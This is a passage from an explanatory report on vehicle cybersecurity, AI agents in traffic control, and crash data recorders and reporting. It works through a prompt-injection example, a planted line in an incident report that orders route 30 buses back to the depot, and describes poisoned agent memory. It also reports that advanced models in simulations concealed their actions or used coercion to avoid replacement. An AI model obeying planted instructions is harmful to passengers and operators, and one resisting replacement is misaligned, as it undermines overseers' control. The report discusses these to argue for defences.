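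Dragon Sector spent two months on the software and got the trains moving. According to a group member's account in Railway Supply, other Polish operators then came forward, and the investigation grew to cover faults in 29 vehicles. The group concluded that Newag had deliberately added conditions under which a train would not move, such as after standing idle for more than ten days. RAILTARGET describes other alleged conditions, based on the train's location or on whether it had travelled a million kilometres.

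Newag denies the findings. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector for copyright infringement and damage to its reputation, and at first accused the group of unauthorised interference with the trains. When the case opened in August 2024, Newag was seeking almost six million złoty, about 1.4 million euros. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has since conceded that the group did not modify the software. SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors have taken up the matter, according to Krechetov and Savenkova.

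If Dragon Sector is right, a firewall or signature check would not have blocked the locks, because they came in the manufacturer's own software. The operators would have needed the right to inspect that software, or a contract that banned such locks and let another workshop remove them.

### Language models with permission to act

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it use other software, for instance to query a traffic database, reroute a bus or unlock a door. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that its mistakes then change something in the world instead of only producing a wrong sentence, as a chatbot's do.

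Agents also have a weakness that ordinary command software mostly lacks. A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data, so it doesn't treat the text on a licence plate as a command. A language model receives both as text, or as images containing text, and can't reliably tell them apart. If someone plants an instruction in material that the model reads, the model may follow it. Researchers have demonstrated this attack, called prompt injection, in real applications.

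*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that read incident reports, messages from travellers and camera images. Much of this material comes from strangers, who could plant instructions in it. For example, an agent that sorts incoming reports for a bus company might receive one that describes a burst water main and ends by telling the reader to send every bus on route 30 back to the depot. A dispatcher would find this odd and ignore it, but an agent might treat it as part of its task. If the agent can issue diversions itself, passengers on route 30 are left waiting. If it can only draft them, the dispatcher can delete the draft before any buses are sent back.

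Nobody has the operating experience to show how often this would happen in traffic management. Li and colleagues reviewed 127 reports on language models in road traffic and urban transit operations. Of these, 97 describe tests on stored data or in simulation, 26 describe demonstrations without a quantitative test, and three present only concepts. One, on the traffic signal model Traffic-R1, describes a supervised trial in live conditions. None documents sustained routine use. Writing about AI in general, Kasneci and Kasneci note that advanced models under pressure in controlled simulations have concealed their actions or used coercion to avoid being replaced, but that such experiments do not show how common this is in deployment.

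A successful trial would prove little about safety, as with the 49 driverless train runs in the Netherlands. After 1,000 commands without a single unauthorised one, an agent's true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. At that rate, a control room that sends 2,000 commands a day would expect six unauthorised ones. Planted text poses a greater risk because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

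Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, so planted text can have a lasting effect. An agent may copy a false report into its notes on Monday and treat the note as fact on Thursday. Nobody looking at Thursday's reports would find anything suspicious.

### Separating suggestions from permission

Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want authorisation to happen outside the model, as in Or's scheme for robots. Planted text can then change only what the model proposes, however persuasive it is. They suggest that low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions need a person to confirm them, and high-risk actions need verification through an independent channel. In a bus fleet, this might mean that an agent can heat a bus by itself, needs a dispatcher's consent to divert one, and can't immobilise one until someone confirms by telephone that it is parked.

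Li and colleagues list more specific checks for each task. Before an analyst relies on a model's answer about road conditions, a person or system should verify that the model had permission to query the data, that the times and places match, and that the data are recent. A proposed response to an incident should follow the official procedure, use available resources, and have explicit approval.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend refusing a request when it is unclear who authorised it. This is right for a request to unlock a car but can be dangerous in traffic. A signal controller that rejects a request to clear a junction because the authorisation is unclear may delay an ambulance. Transport systems therefore need a safe default for each function, such as a fixed timing plan for traffic lights, and a way for a person to act directly.

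The other defences apply to people as well as to AI agents, and least privilege comes first. Suppose 500 employees can log in to a portal for a million cars, and each account has a one in 1,000 chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year. The chance that at least one account does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If every account can command every car, this is also the yearly chance that an intruder gains access to the whole fleet. Restricting commands to 20 accounts lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If each of those 20 can reach only the 50,000 cars in its own region, one stolen account exposes a twentieth of the fleet.

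Expiring credentials limit how long a stolen account remains useful. For example, a technician who needs to run a remote diagnosis might get access to one bus for two hours. Two-person approval suits rare and serious commands, provided both people check the request. If each wrongly approves one bad request in 100 and they judge independently, one bad request in 10,000 gets through. If one trusts the other without checking, close to one in 100 gets through.

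A local veto gives someone near the vehicle the final decision. Ruter's firewall is one example, and a switch in the cab that disconnects the modem from the controls would be another. Of these defences, only a local veto also works against the manufacturer, because the manufacturer controls the accounts, the servers and the signing keys.

### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two United Nations regulations set the main international rules for road vehicles. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new type of car, van, lorry or bus must first show an authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of fixed procedures for finding and reducing security risks from the design stage until well after the sale. It must also assess the risks of the vehicle type itself, test the protections, watch for attacks on vehicles in use and report to the authority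 at least once a year. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including attacks through their servers and misuse of access rights by staff. The regulation therefore also covers systems outside the vehicle, such as portals like Subaru's.

Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, keep track of which software each vehicle has, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must be able to inform the user before an update but does not have to ask for consent, so the regulation gives an operator like Ruter no veto.

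Neither regulation applies to trains, and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, has not adopted either one. Both also depend heavily on documented procedures. EY's review for Movia shows the limits of that approach, since a manufacturer can have complete paperwork while an operator still does not know what the modem in its buses can reach.

### The case for keeping the connection

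Investigators in Norway found that disconnecting a bus by removing its SIM card would stop anyone from disabling it remotely, but would also shut off other essential services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. EY told Movia that remote diagnostics and updates help to maintain buses, but make operators more dependent on manufacturers.

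The best argument for keeping vehicles connected is safety, because remote updates can fix faults sooner. Suppose a fleet of 300 buses has a fault in its brake software and the workshop can update ten buses a day. The last bus waits 30 days, and together the buses spend roughly 4,500 days in service with the fault. A remote update could reach all of them overnight. The VDL bus in Ruter's test cannot receive updates over the air, so nobody can tamper with it remotely through that channel, but someone has to visit it for every repair. Subaru, by contrast, could protect every car at once because the flaw was on its own server.

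The same speed makes a bad update more dangerous, since it too could reach all 300 buses overnight. An operator can reduce this risk by holding the brake update for two days and trying it on a few buses first. The fleet would then spend a total of about 600 days in service with the fault, still far fewer than with workshop visits. A delay like this, with a faster route for emergencies, seems a better default than automatic installation or permanent disconnection.

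In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, asks the road authority to find out whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection and what the consequences would be. The authority must also establish which national measures the European Economic Area agreement allows, because Norway shares its vehicle rules with the EU and may not be free to add its own veto. The results are due by 1 February 2027.

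## What transport recorders capture and what they leave out

A bad update, a remote command and a mistake by a vehicle's own software can all cause the same crash, and recorded data may be investigators' only way to tell them apart. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) says that when no human is driving, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision. Most recorders in service store how the vehicle moved and what its operator did, but little or nothing about what any software perceived or decided.

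### How a triggered recorder works

A car's event data recorder (EDR) usually shares a computer with the airbags. While the car is running, the recorder writes readings such as speed and braking into a temporary memory just large enough for one record. New readings replace the oldest, so on an uneventful trip each one is lost within seconds.

A crash above a set severity, or one that fires the airbags, triggers a permanent record. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, the recorder copies its temporary memory into a chip that keeps its contents without power. Since the crash may have cut off the battery, capacitors hold enough energy to finish the copy. If the airbags fired, the recorder locks the record so that nothing can overwrite it. Investigators copy the data with a tool that the manufacturer must make commercially available, and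 the original stays in the car.

The weak point is the trigger, because a collision that doesn't reach it may leave no record. The US threshold is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian. If the two briefly move together after the impact, the car slows by only

50 × 80 / 1,880 ≈ 2.1 km/h.

A crash that kills someone outside the car can therefore fall well below the threshold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also be a trigger. NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of its rule.

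### Five seconds or twenty

The US standard, Part 563, sets requirements for any recorder a manufacturer fits, but does not oblige manufacturers to fit one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies. A compliant recorder must store the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. If it also stores engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking or stability control, the standard's timing rules apply to those too.

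Until now, the rules have required recorders to store five seconds of data before a crash, with each element sampled twice a second. The amended rule requires 20 seconds at ten samples a second. Manufacturers were due to comply from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed this. The new requirement will apply to 25 per cent of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from 1 September 2028, and the share will rise each year, reaching 100 per cent on 1 September 2031. Manufacturers had argued that they needed time to redesign memory and backup power, and that some might otherwise switch their recorders off, which the law allows. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the changes needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory.

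The case for 20 seconds comes from a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA. It found that five-second records missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of crashes at junctions and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90 per cent of the cases studied. Without the junction crashes, 12.3 seconds would be enough. General Motors considered eight seconds sufficient, and SAE's recorder committee argued that the extra time would mostly show steady driving.

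The higher sampling rate is easier to justify. A recorder that samples twice a second has a 40 per cent chance of missing a 0.3-second tap on the brake, while one that samples ten times a second will always catch it. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres between samples at the old rate and less than 3 metres at the new one.

The timing is still imprecise. The rule allows a sample labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. NHTSA accepts that it may not be possible to truly synchronise data from a car's internal network.

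More samples also don't show who was in control. Suppose a car with partial automation drifts out of its lane on a motorway. The record would show 108 km/h, no braking and a slight turn of the steering wheel, whether the driver or the lane-keeping software had turned it. Some manufacturers voluntarily record whether functions such as adaptive cruise control were on, but Part 563 does not require it. Several commenters thought such data would be more useful than extra seconds of recording. NHTSA agreed that the data might help but left the matter for a possible later rule.

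### Recorders in aircraft, ships and trains

Recording differs greatly between transport modes. Outside road transport, recorders mostly run continuously, so they don't depend on a trigger. TRL, a British transport research organisation, looked to other modes for models when it drew up data requirements for automated vehicles in its *Minimum Dataset Specification*.

| Recorder | Where the rules require it | How much it keeps | Sampling | Main contents |
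|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car EDR (US) | Nowhere, but rules apply if fitted | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | 2 a second, rising to 10 | Speed, accelerator, brake |
| Flight data recorder | Airliners | 25 hours | Often 1 to 8 a second, depending on the reading | Altitude, airspeed, control positions, autopilot modes |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Airliners | 2 hours on older equipment, 25 on newer | Continuous sound | Crew speech, radio calls, audible warnings |
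| Ship voyage data recorder | Passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages | 48 hours in protected capsules, 30 days in the main unit | Continuous sound, a radar image every 15 seconds | Position, speed, heading, rudder and engine orders, alarms, bridge speech |
| Train event recorder (US) | Lead locomotives of trains that run faster than 30 mph | 48 hours | Typically about once a second | Speed, throttle, brakes, cab signals, horn |

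The ship figures apply to recorders fitted since July 2014. A ship's recorder has its own battery, which keeps it recording bridge audio for two hours after a power failure.

Recorders that run continuously overwrite old data unless somebody stops them. If an aircraft flies on for three hours after a dangerous event, a two-hour voice recorder will have erased the crew's conversation about it before landing. US law now requires airlines to move to 25-hour recorders by 2030.

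Flight data recorders store many automatic commands as well as the pilots' own, which is aviation's main advantage for the study of automation. The recorder on the Lion Air flight kept manual and automatic trim commands separately, so the Indonesian investigators could determine how many seconds the captain took to counter MCAS. Part 563 does not require a car's EDR to distinguish automatic braking or steering from the driver's.

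Even a flight data recorder would be of limited help with a neural network. The recorder stores the commands that reach the controls and the modes that the pilots or computers select. For a rule-based function like MCAS, engineers can work out the rest from the specification. For a learned model, they would also need to know the inputs the model received.

### Recording whether a person or the software was driving

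For road vehicles, the UN addresses this with the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to NHTSA, an event data recorder (EDR) stores a continuous series of measurements, while a DSSAD stores timestamped "flags" that show whether a human or a machine was driving.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, introduced the requirement for a recorder. The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a minimum risk manoeuvre (usually a controlled stop), detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. For some events, it also logs the reason, such as whether the system asked the driver to take over because of a planned event (like the end of the motorway) or because the driver was absent. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second,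 and the system must also identify the software version.

These entries can settle an argument about responsibility. If the log shows a takeover request at 14:03:07, a steering override by the driver at 14:03:11 and a collision at 14:03:12, the driver took over about four seconds after the request and was in control for about the last second. But at 130 km/h a car travels only 36 metres in a second, and the log doesn't show what the software detected before it issued the request.

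The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, goes further. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it in June 2026, but under the treaty it is still a draft. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation enters into force unless more than one-fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

The UN working group moved its recording guidance into an annex of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, the guidance covers timestamped entries that show when the system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or starts a fallback response. It also covers a continuous series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, which is saved after a collision or another trigger. GlobalAutoRegs'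 *ADS* (2026) reports a correction that requires visual images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, the group has also approved definitions for detected objects, so that a record can include what the software detected around the vehicle.

Data may stay in the vehicle or go to a server. In either case, the working group's guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, requires them to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. If the vehicle has manual controls, a display inside it must show when the system was switched on and off, but data protection rules may restrict who sees the exact times.

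Power failure is a harder problem for this kind of recorder than for an EDR because this kind has far more data to save. Regulation 157 requires the data to survive a severe crash and remain retrievable without the vehicle's main power supply. In February 2026, the working group agreed on wording for the new regulation about power and communication failures, but it had not decided whether storage must resist fire. Fire matters more if the only copy is on board than if there is also one on a server, though the vehicle must still have a connection when it needs to send the data.

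Regulators also haven't settled how recorders should handle near misses. The European Commission has proposed triggering a recording based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. For example, a 20-metre gap shrinking by 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of two seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* includes the proposal and a response from industry. Such a trigger could record a dangerous pass that ended without contact, but a high threshold would also fill the memory with ordinary city driving. In March 2026 the working group concluded that it still had to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording them would improve safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

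The United States has no equivalent rule in force. NHTSA treats the EDR and the DSSAD as separate systems, and says it would have to begin a rulemaking if the country voted for a global technical regulation that required a DSSAD.

### What it takes to reconstruct an AI decision

Suppose that at dusk a driverless shuttle hits the back of a trailer parked at the roadside. An attendant is on board, and a remote assistant can suggest a path when the software requests one. Investigators would need eight kinds of information to find out what went wrong.

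| Information | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Software and model version | Which system was driving, so that engineers can test the same one |
| Sensor input | Whether the trailer was visible to the cameras and lidar |
| Detected objects and confidence | Whether the software found the trailer, what it took it for and how sure it was |
| Active mode | Whether the software or the attendant was driving |
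| Limits in force | Which speed and braking limits applied, and whether a runtime monitor overrode the software |
| Alerts | Whether anyone received a warning, and when |
| Human and remote inputs | Whether the attendant braked or the remote assistant suggested a path |
| Synchronised clocks | In what order all this happened |

The images and the list of detected objects are most useful together. If the trailer is clear in the images but missing from the list, the detector failed. If the list contains the trailer with a confidence of 0.42 and the software ignores anything below 0.5, engineers should look at that threshold. If the confidence was 0.97 and the shuttle still did not brake, the fault is in a later stage, perhaps path planning or a limit on emergency braking. These cases need different repairs, but the shuttle's speed and brake readings could be the same in all three.

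Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the camera computer logs the detection of a trailer at 10.0 seconds past the minute, and the brake computer logs braking at 10.3. The software appears to have braked in response to the detection. But if the camera computer's clock was 0.4 seconds behind the brake computer's, the detection came 0.1 seconds after braking began, and something else must have triggered the brakes.

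An AI agent that sends commands to a fleet needs a similar record, but its input is the text it reads, including any notes it kept from earlier sessions. If it orders buses back to their depot, investigators would want that text, the instructions from its developers, each command it tried to issue, the permissions it held at the time and the name of anyone who approved the command. They could not tell a planted instruction from a dispatcher's mistake if the log contained only the final command.

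Part 563 covers almost nothing in the table. Regulation 157 covers the mode, the software version and some of the alerts and human inputs. Regulation 185 should add much of the missing perception data, though countries are still working out details. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the United Kingdom named recording after a vehicle has left its design domain as one of the open questions and set out three possible solutions.

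### Why a replay may not reproduce the decision

With the sensor data and the right version of the software, engineers can rerun the model on a test bench. A simple program should give the same output for the same input, but a large learned system can behave differently the second time.

The recording may differ from what the model received. Cameras produce so much data that recorders usually compress it, and compression removes fine detail. A faint edge that separated the trailer from the dusk sky may be missing from the stored image.

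Earlier images can also affect the output of driving software, because it tracks objects over time. If the software began tracking the trailer nine seconds before the crash but the recording starts seven seconds before, the replay will lack the first two seconds of tracking. To include that history, engineers would have to save the software's internal state as well as the images.

Timing can also make results vary between runs. An image that arrives on time on the test bench may arrive late on a busy computer, and the software may skip it. Rounding has a smaller effect. Computers round the results of most additions, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and chips that do thousands of sums at once do not always use the same order. A confidence score of 0.5000001 in one run might be 0.4999999 in the next. This rarely matters, but if the software only reacts to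 objects that score above 0.5, it would react to the object in the first run and ignore it in the second.

A replay also can't show directly what would have happened if the software had acted differently. If the shuttle had braked a second earlier, its cameras would have filmed the trailer from other positions. Those views were never recorded, so engineers have to simulate them, and the simulation adds its own errors.

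The problem is worse with some newer "end-to-end" systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision, and may produce no separate list of detected objects to save. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, Japan raised concerns that such systems' decisions are hard to examine and reproduce, and that root causes are hard to find after accidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need separate requirements.

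When a replay fails, investigators may ask the AI for an explanation. A language model that controls or supervises a vehicle can readily produce one, such as "I did not brake because I took the trailer for a shadow." The model generates that sentence in a new calculation after the crash. The explanation may be right, but the model could produce an equally fluent one if the real cause were a late image or a limit on the brakes. The same caution applies to coloured maps that highlight which parts of an image supposedly influenced a model, because another program computes them afterwards.

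A record is data the system stored as it acted, with a timestamp and some protection against later changes. Explanations are still useful as hypotheses. Engineers could test the shadow explanation by brightening the trailer in the stored images and running the model again. If the model still fails to brake, the explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

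Basic data cost very little to store. NHTSA calculates that recording all seven elements for longer and at a higher rate needs only about 1.33 extra kilobytes per event, and estimates that upgrading a recorder would cost 87 cents to $2.20. The manufacturers' trade association put the cost at $5.40 per vehicle, partly because many recorders share their memory, processor and backup power with the airbags.

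Images take up far more storage than simpler data. A camera with two million pixels that takes 30 colour images a second produces about 180 megabytes of raw data a second. Eight such cameras would produce 20 gigabytes in the 14 seconds around a trigger and more than five terabytes in an hour. Compression makes the amount manageable but makes a replay somewhat less accurate. It therefore makes sense to record images only around triggers and to keep simpler data for much longer.

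Longer records also reveal more about people. In the United States, the data in an EDR belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent, a court order or another legal exception to access them. Safety researchers, for example, may use the data if they do not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle's identification number. A rule based on ownership works poorly for camera images, because they also show pedestrians and cyclists who do not own the car and have not consented to being recorded. Sound from a cockpit or a ship's bridge is also sensitive, and aviation and shipping accept these recordings partly because rules restrict who may listen and for what purpose.

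Access controls have to protect the recorded evidence as well as the people it describes. A vehicle technology group within the engineering association IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data, and proposed encrypted keys for the owner and others with a legal right to the data. NHTSA declined to add this to its rule because it went beyond what the agency had proposed. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists protection from tampering, secure access for authorised parties and a fixed retention period among the standards that a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) must meet.

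Manufacturers have another reason to limit disclosure, because detailed logs could help a competitor copy a valuable trained model. But investigators could examine the model without publishing it or taking it away. The vehicle could store a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and the manufacturer could deposit a sealed copy with an independent body. After a crash, investigators could check that the fingerprints match and run the copy under supervision. This protects the design but works only if the manufacturer keeps every version it has released and the tools needed to run them.

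The software version, the active mode, the alerts and the source of each command take up a few bytes apiece. They show no faces and reveal little about how a model works, so privacy and secrecy are weak reasons to leave them out.

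## Missing, withheld and unreported crash data

Crash data can be missing or inaccessible for five reasons. The vehicle may never record the data. The recording may break off or be lost before anyone copies it. If it survives, only the manufacturer may be able to read it. A company may know what the recording contains and not tell the authorities. And if neither the manufacturer nor the regulator hears about a crash, nobody looks for the data. Better recorders would prevent some of these gaps, but not those caused by companies withholding data.

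### Data that no one recorded

In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, and neither they nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes and describes how much data the investigators lacked.

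In Philadelphia, the Ford's BlueCruise module worked as intended, but it was designed to keep only two seconds of data from before the impact, which covered the last 65 metres at 72 mph (116 km/h). Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the short record limited what investigators could learn about whether that car had hidden the stopped vehicles from the Ford until it moved. The Ford also did not record whether its speed-limit assistant was on, although it was speeding through a 45 mph work zone. One of the stopped cars, a 2006 Toyota Prius, had a recorder that could register a rear impact, but only with the ignition on. Its memory held three unrelated events and nothing about the crash.

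Ford recorded its automation data even though no US rule required it. The NTSB had asked for such data in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation planned to propose additional recording requirements for these cars, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. The NTSB now wants every new Level 2 car in the United States to record at least whether the system was available, whether it was on or had rejected an attempt to turn it on, which alerts the driver received, and any faults.

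### Recordings that were lost

In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police footage shows its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the recording was missing. A separate service that sends BlueCruise data to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact, or about 11 kilometres at the car's final speed. Investigators could still study the last five seconds because the airbag computer and the driver monitoring module had each kept a record.

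On 29 December 2024 Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, landed with its wheels up at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The accident did not involve AI. According to South Korea's transport ministry, the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder both stopped about four minutes before the impact, at around the time the crew reported a bird strike. They probably lost electrical power. Since 2010 the United States has required new airliners to have a backup power supply that keeps the voice recorder running for about ten minutes, but this aircraft dated from 2009 and did not have one.

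The missing minutes cover most of what the crew did after the bird strike. Investigators had to rely more on radio recordings, airport video and the wreckage. In July 2025 they cancelled a public briefing about the engines after bereaved families objected that it blamed the pilots without enough evidence. Having two recorders gives little protection against losing data in a power failure if both use the same power supply.

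Losing data can also create a danger before any accident. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, a signalling system sends speed limits to a display in the driver's cab. According to the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the signalling computer restarted one evening in October 2017 without loading the temporary speed restrictions, but a screen in the control centre showed them as loaded. The designers expected signallers to use this screen to check that the data had loaded, so the check could not reveal the fault. Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30, which gave people there too little warning. Nobody was hurt, and staff discovered the fault only because a driver reported that the restrictions were missing from the cab display. This was conventional software, but an automated vehicle's status screen could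 mislead its operators in the same way if it showed what the software was meant to load instead of what the vehicle received.

### Data that only the manufacturer can read

Anyone can buy the tool that reads an ordinary event data recorder, but investigators needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data. Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without that help, according to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the local police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB investigates only a small share of fatal road crashes, and local police handling the others may have less success getting a manufacturer's help.

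It can also be unclear whether a company is unable to find data or unwilling to hand them over, which was the dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

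According to evidence at the trial, the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find this package. It located its copy after a specialist working for the plaintiffs found traces of the file and its transfer to Tesla on the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been clumsy but had not withheld anything on purpose. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), a critical commentary, takes the plaintiffs' side.

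In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, which had to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that the driver was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the collision. The jury considered claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone deliberately hid the file. If the car had kept its own copy until investigators could read it, there would have been much less to dispute.

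### When the data clear the automation

Crash records can also help a manufacturer. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 travelling at more than 70 mph left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the NTSB found in July that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software.

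Without a record of the pedal, the public would have had only conflicting accounts from the driver and the company. The finding makes the software an unlikely cause of the acceleration, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Drivers sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake. An investigator could also reasonably ask whether the car should have resisted full acceleration on a residential street. NHTSA was conducting its own investigation.

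The driver at Key Largo also had his foot on the accelerator, but the jury held Tesla partly responsible. Autopilot was still steering, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use it on that kind of road. A pedal record can show who controlled the speed, but a court may also have to decide whether the system should have been available.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

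Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had good recordings of its most serious accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car braked too late to slow down much and ran over her at about 30 km/h.

The car stopped, and its software then wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The programmed response to a minor side collision was to pull over and clear the lane, so the car set off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about six metres, reaching roughly 12 km/h, before it detected a wheel problem and stopped for good. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

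Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to analyse the accident, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs after the impact, but the software did not keep track of her as a person. Because the software misjudged the collision, the car pulled over, which is often sensible after a light knock in traffic, and dragged her. Staying still would have prevented the dragging.

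By the next morning, Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. In its early statements to the press, Cruise described the first impact but left out the dragging, and it showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. In meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played or tried to play a longer video but did not mention the dragging aloud. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel said that staff had intended regulators to see the dragging for themselves in the video, and that poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings. The firm found no deliberate plan to mislead regulators but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the dragging in its first meeting and had learned of it from another agency.

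Cruise also left the dragging out of written crash reports to NHTSA, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Cruise received penalties in 2024 for its incomplete account.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
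|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the accident |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | Providing a false record to a federal investigation |

The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if Cruise met certain conditions. The fines were small for a company that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion, but the suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. If a regulator had received the complete recording automatically, it would not have depended on what Cruise staff chose to mention.

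### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA's reporting order also covers partial automation. A manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report any of these crashes after learning of it. Before that, they had one day to report the most serious ones. A crash can go unreported without the company missing a deadline if the company doesn't hear about it.

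Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked for details. Both cars could transmit data, but Ford had not designed its data services to detect crashes, and those services did not report whether an airbag had gone off. The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

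Companies with better crash detection can also report crashes late. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing numerous reports of crashes from several months or more earlier. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In a separate investigation of how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility, NHTSA describes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The day after it filed the report, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility.

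### Why the crash counts cannot rank manufacturers

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 incident reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Nine other manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. These counts do not show that Tesla's system is far more dangerous than the others.

Tesla is much better than other manufacturers at finding out about crashes. The NTSB found that 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came from telematics, the data its cars send back, while Ford had at most two such reports. Across all manufacturers, 74 per cent of reports came from telematics, and nearly all of those were Tesla's. Without the telematics reports, Tesla would have roughly 415 of the remaining 750, or about 55 per cent. That isn't a fair estimate of its true share either, because Tesla would have heard about some of the excluded crashes from customers or the police. But it suggests that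 a manufacturer's count depends heavily on how it learns about crashes.

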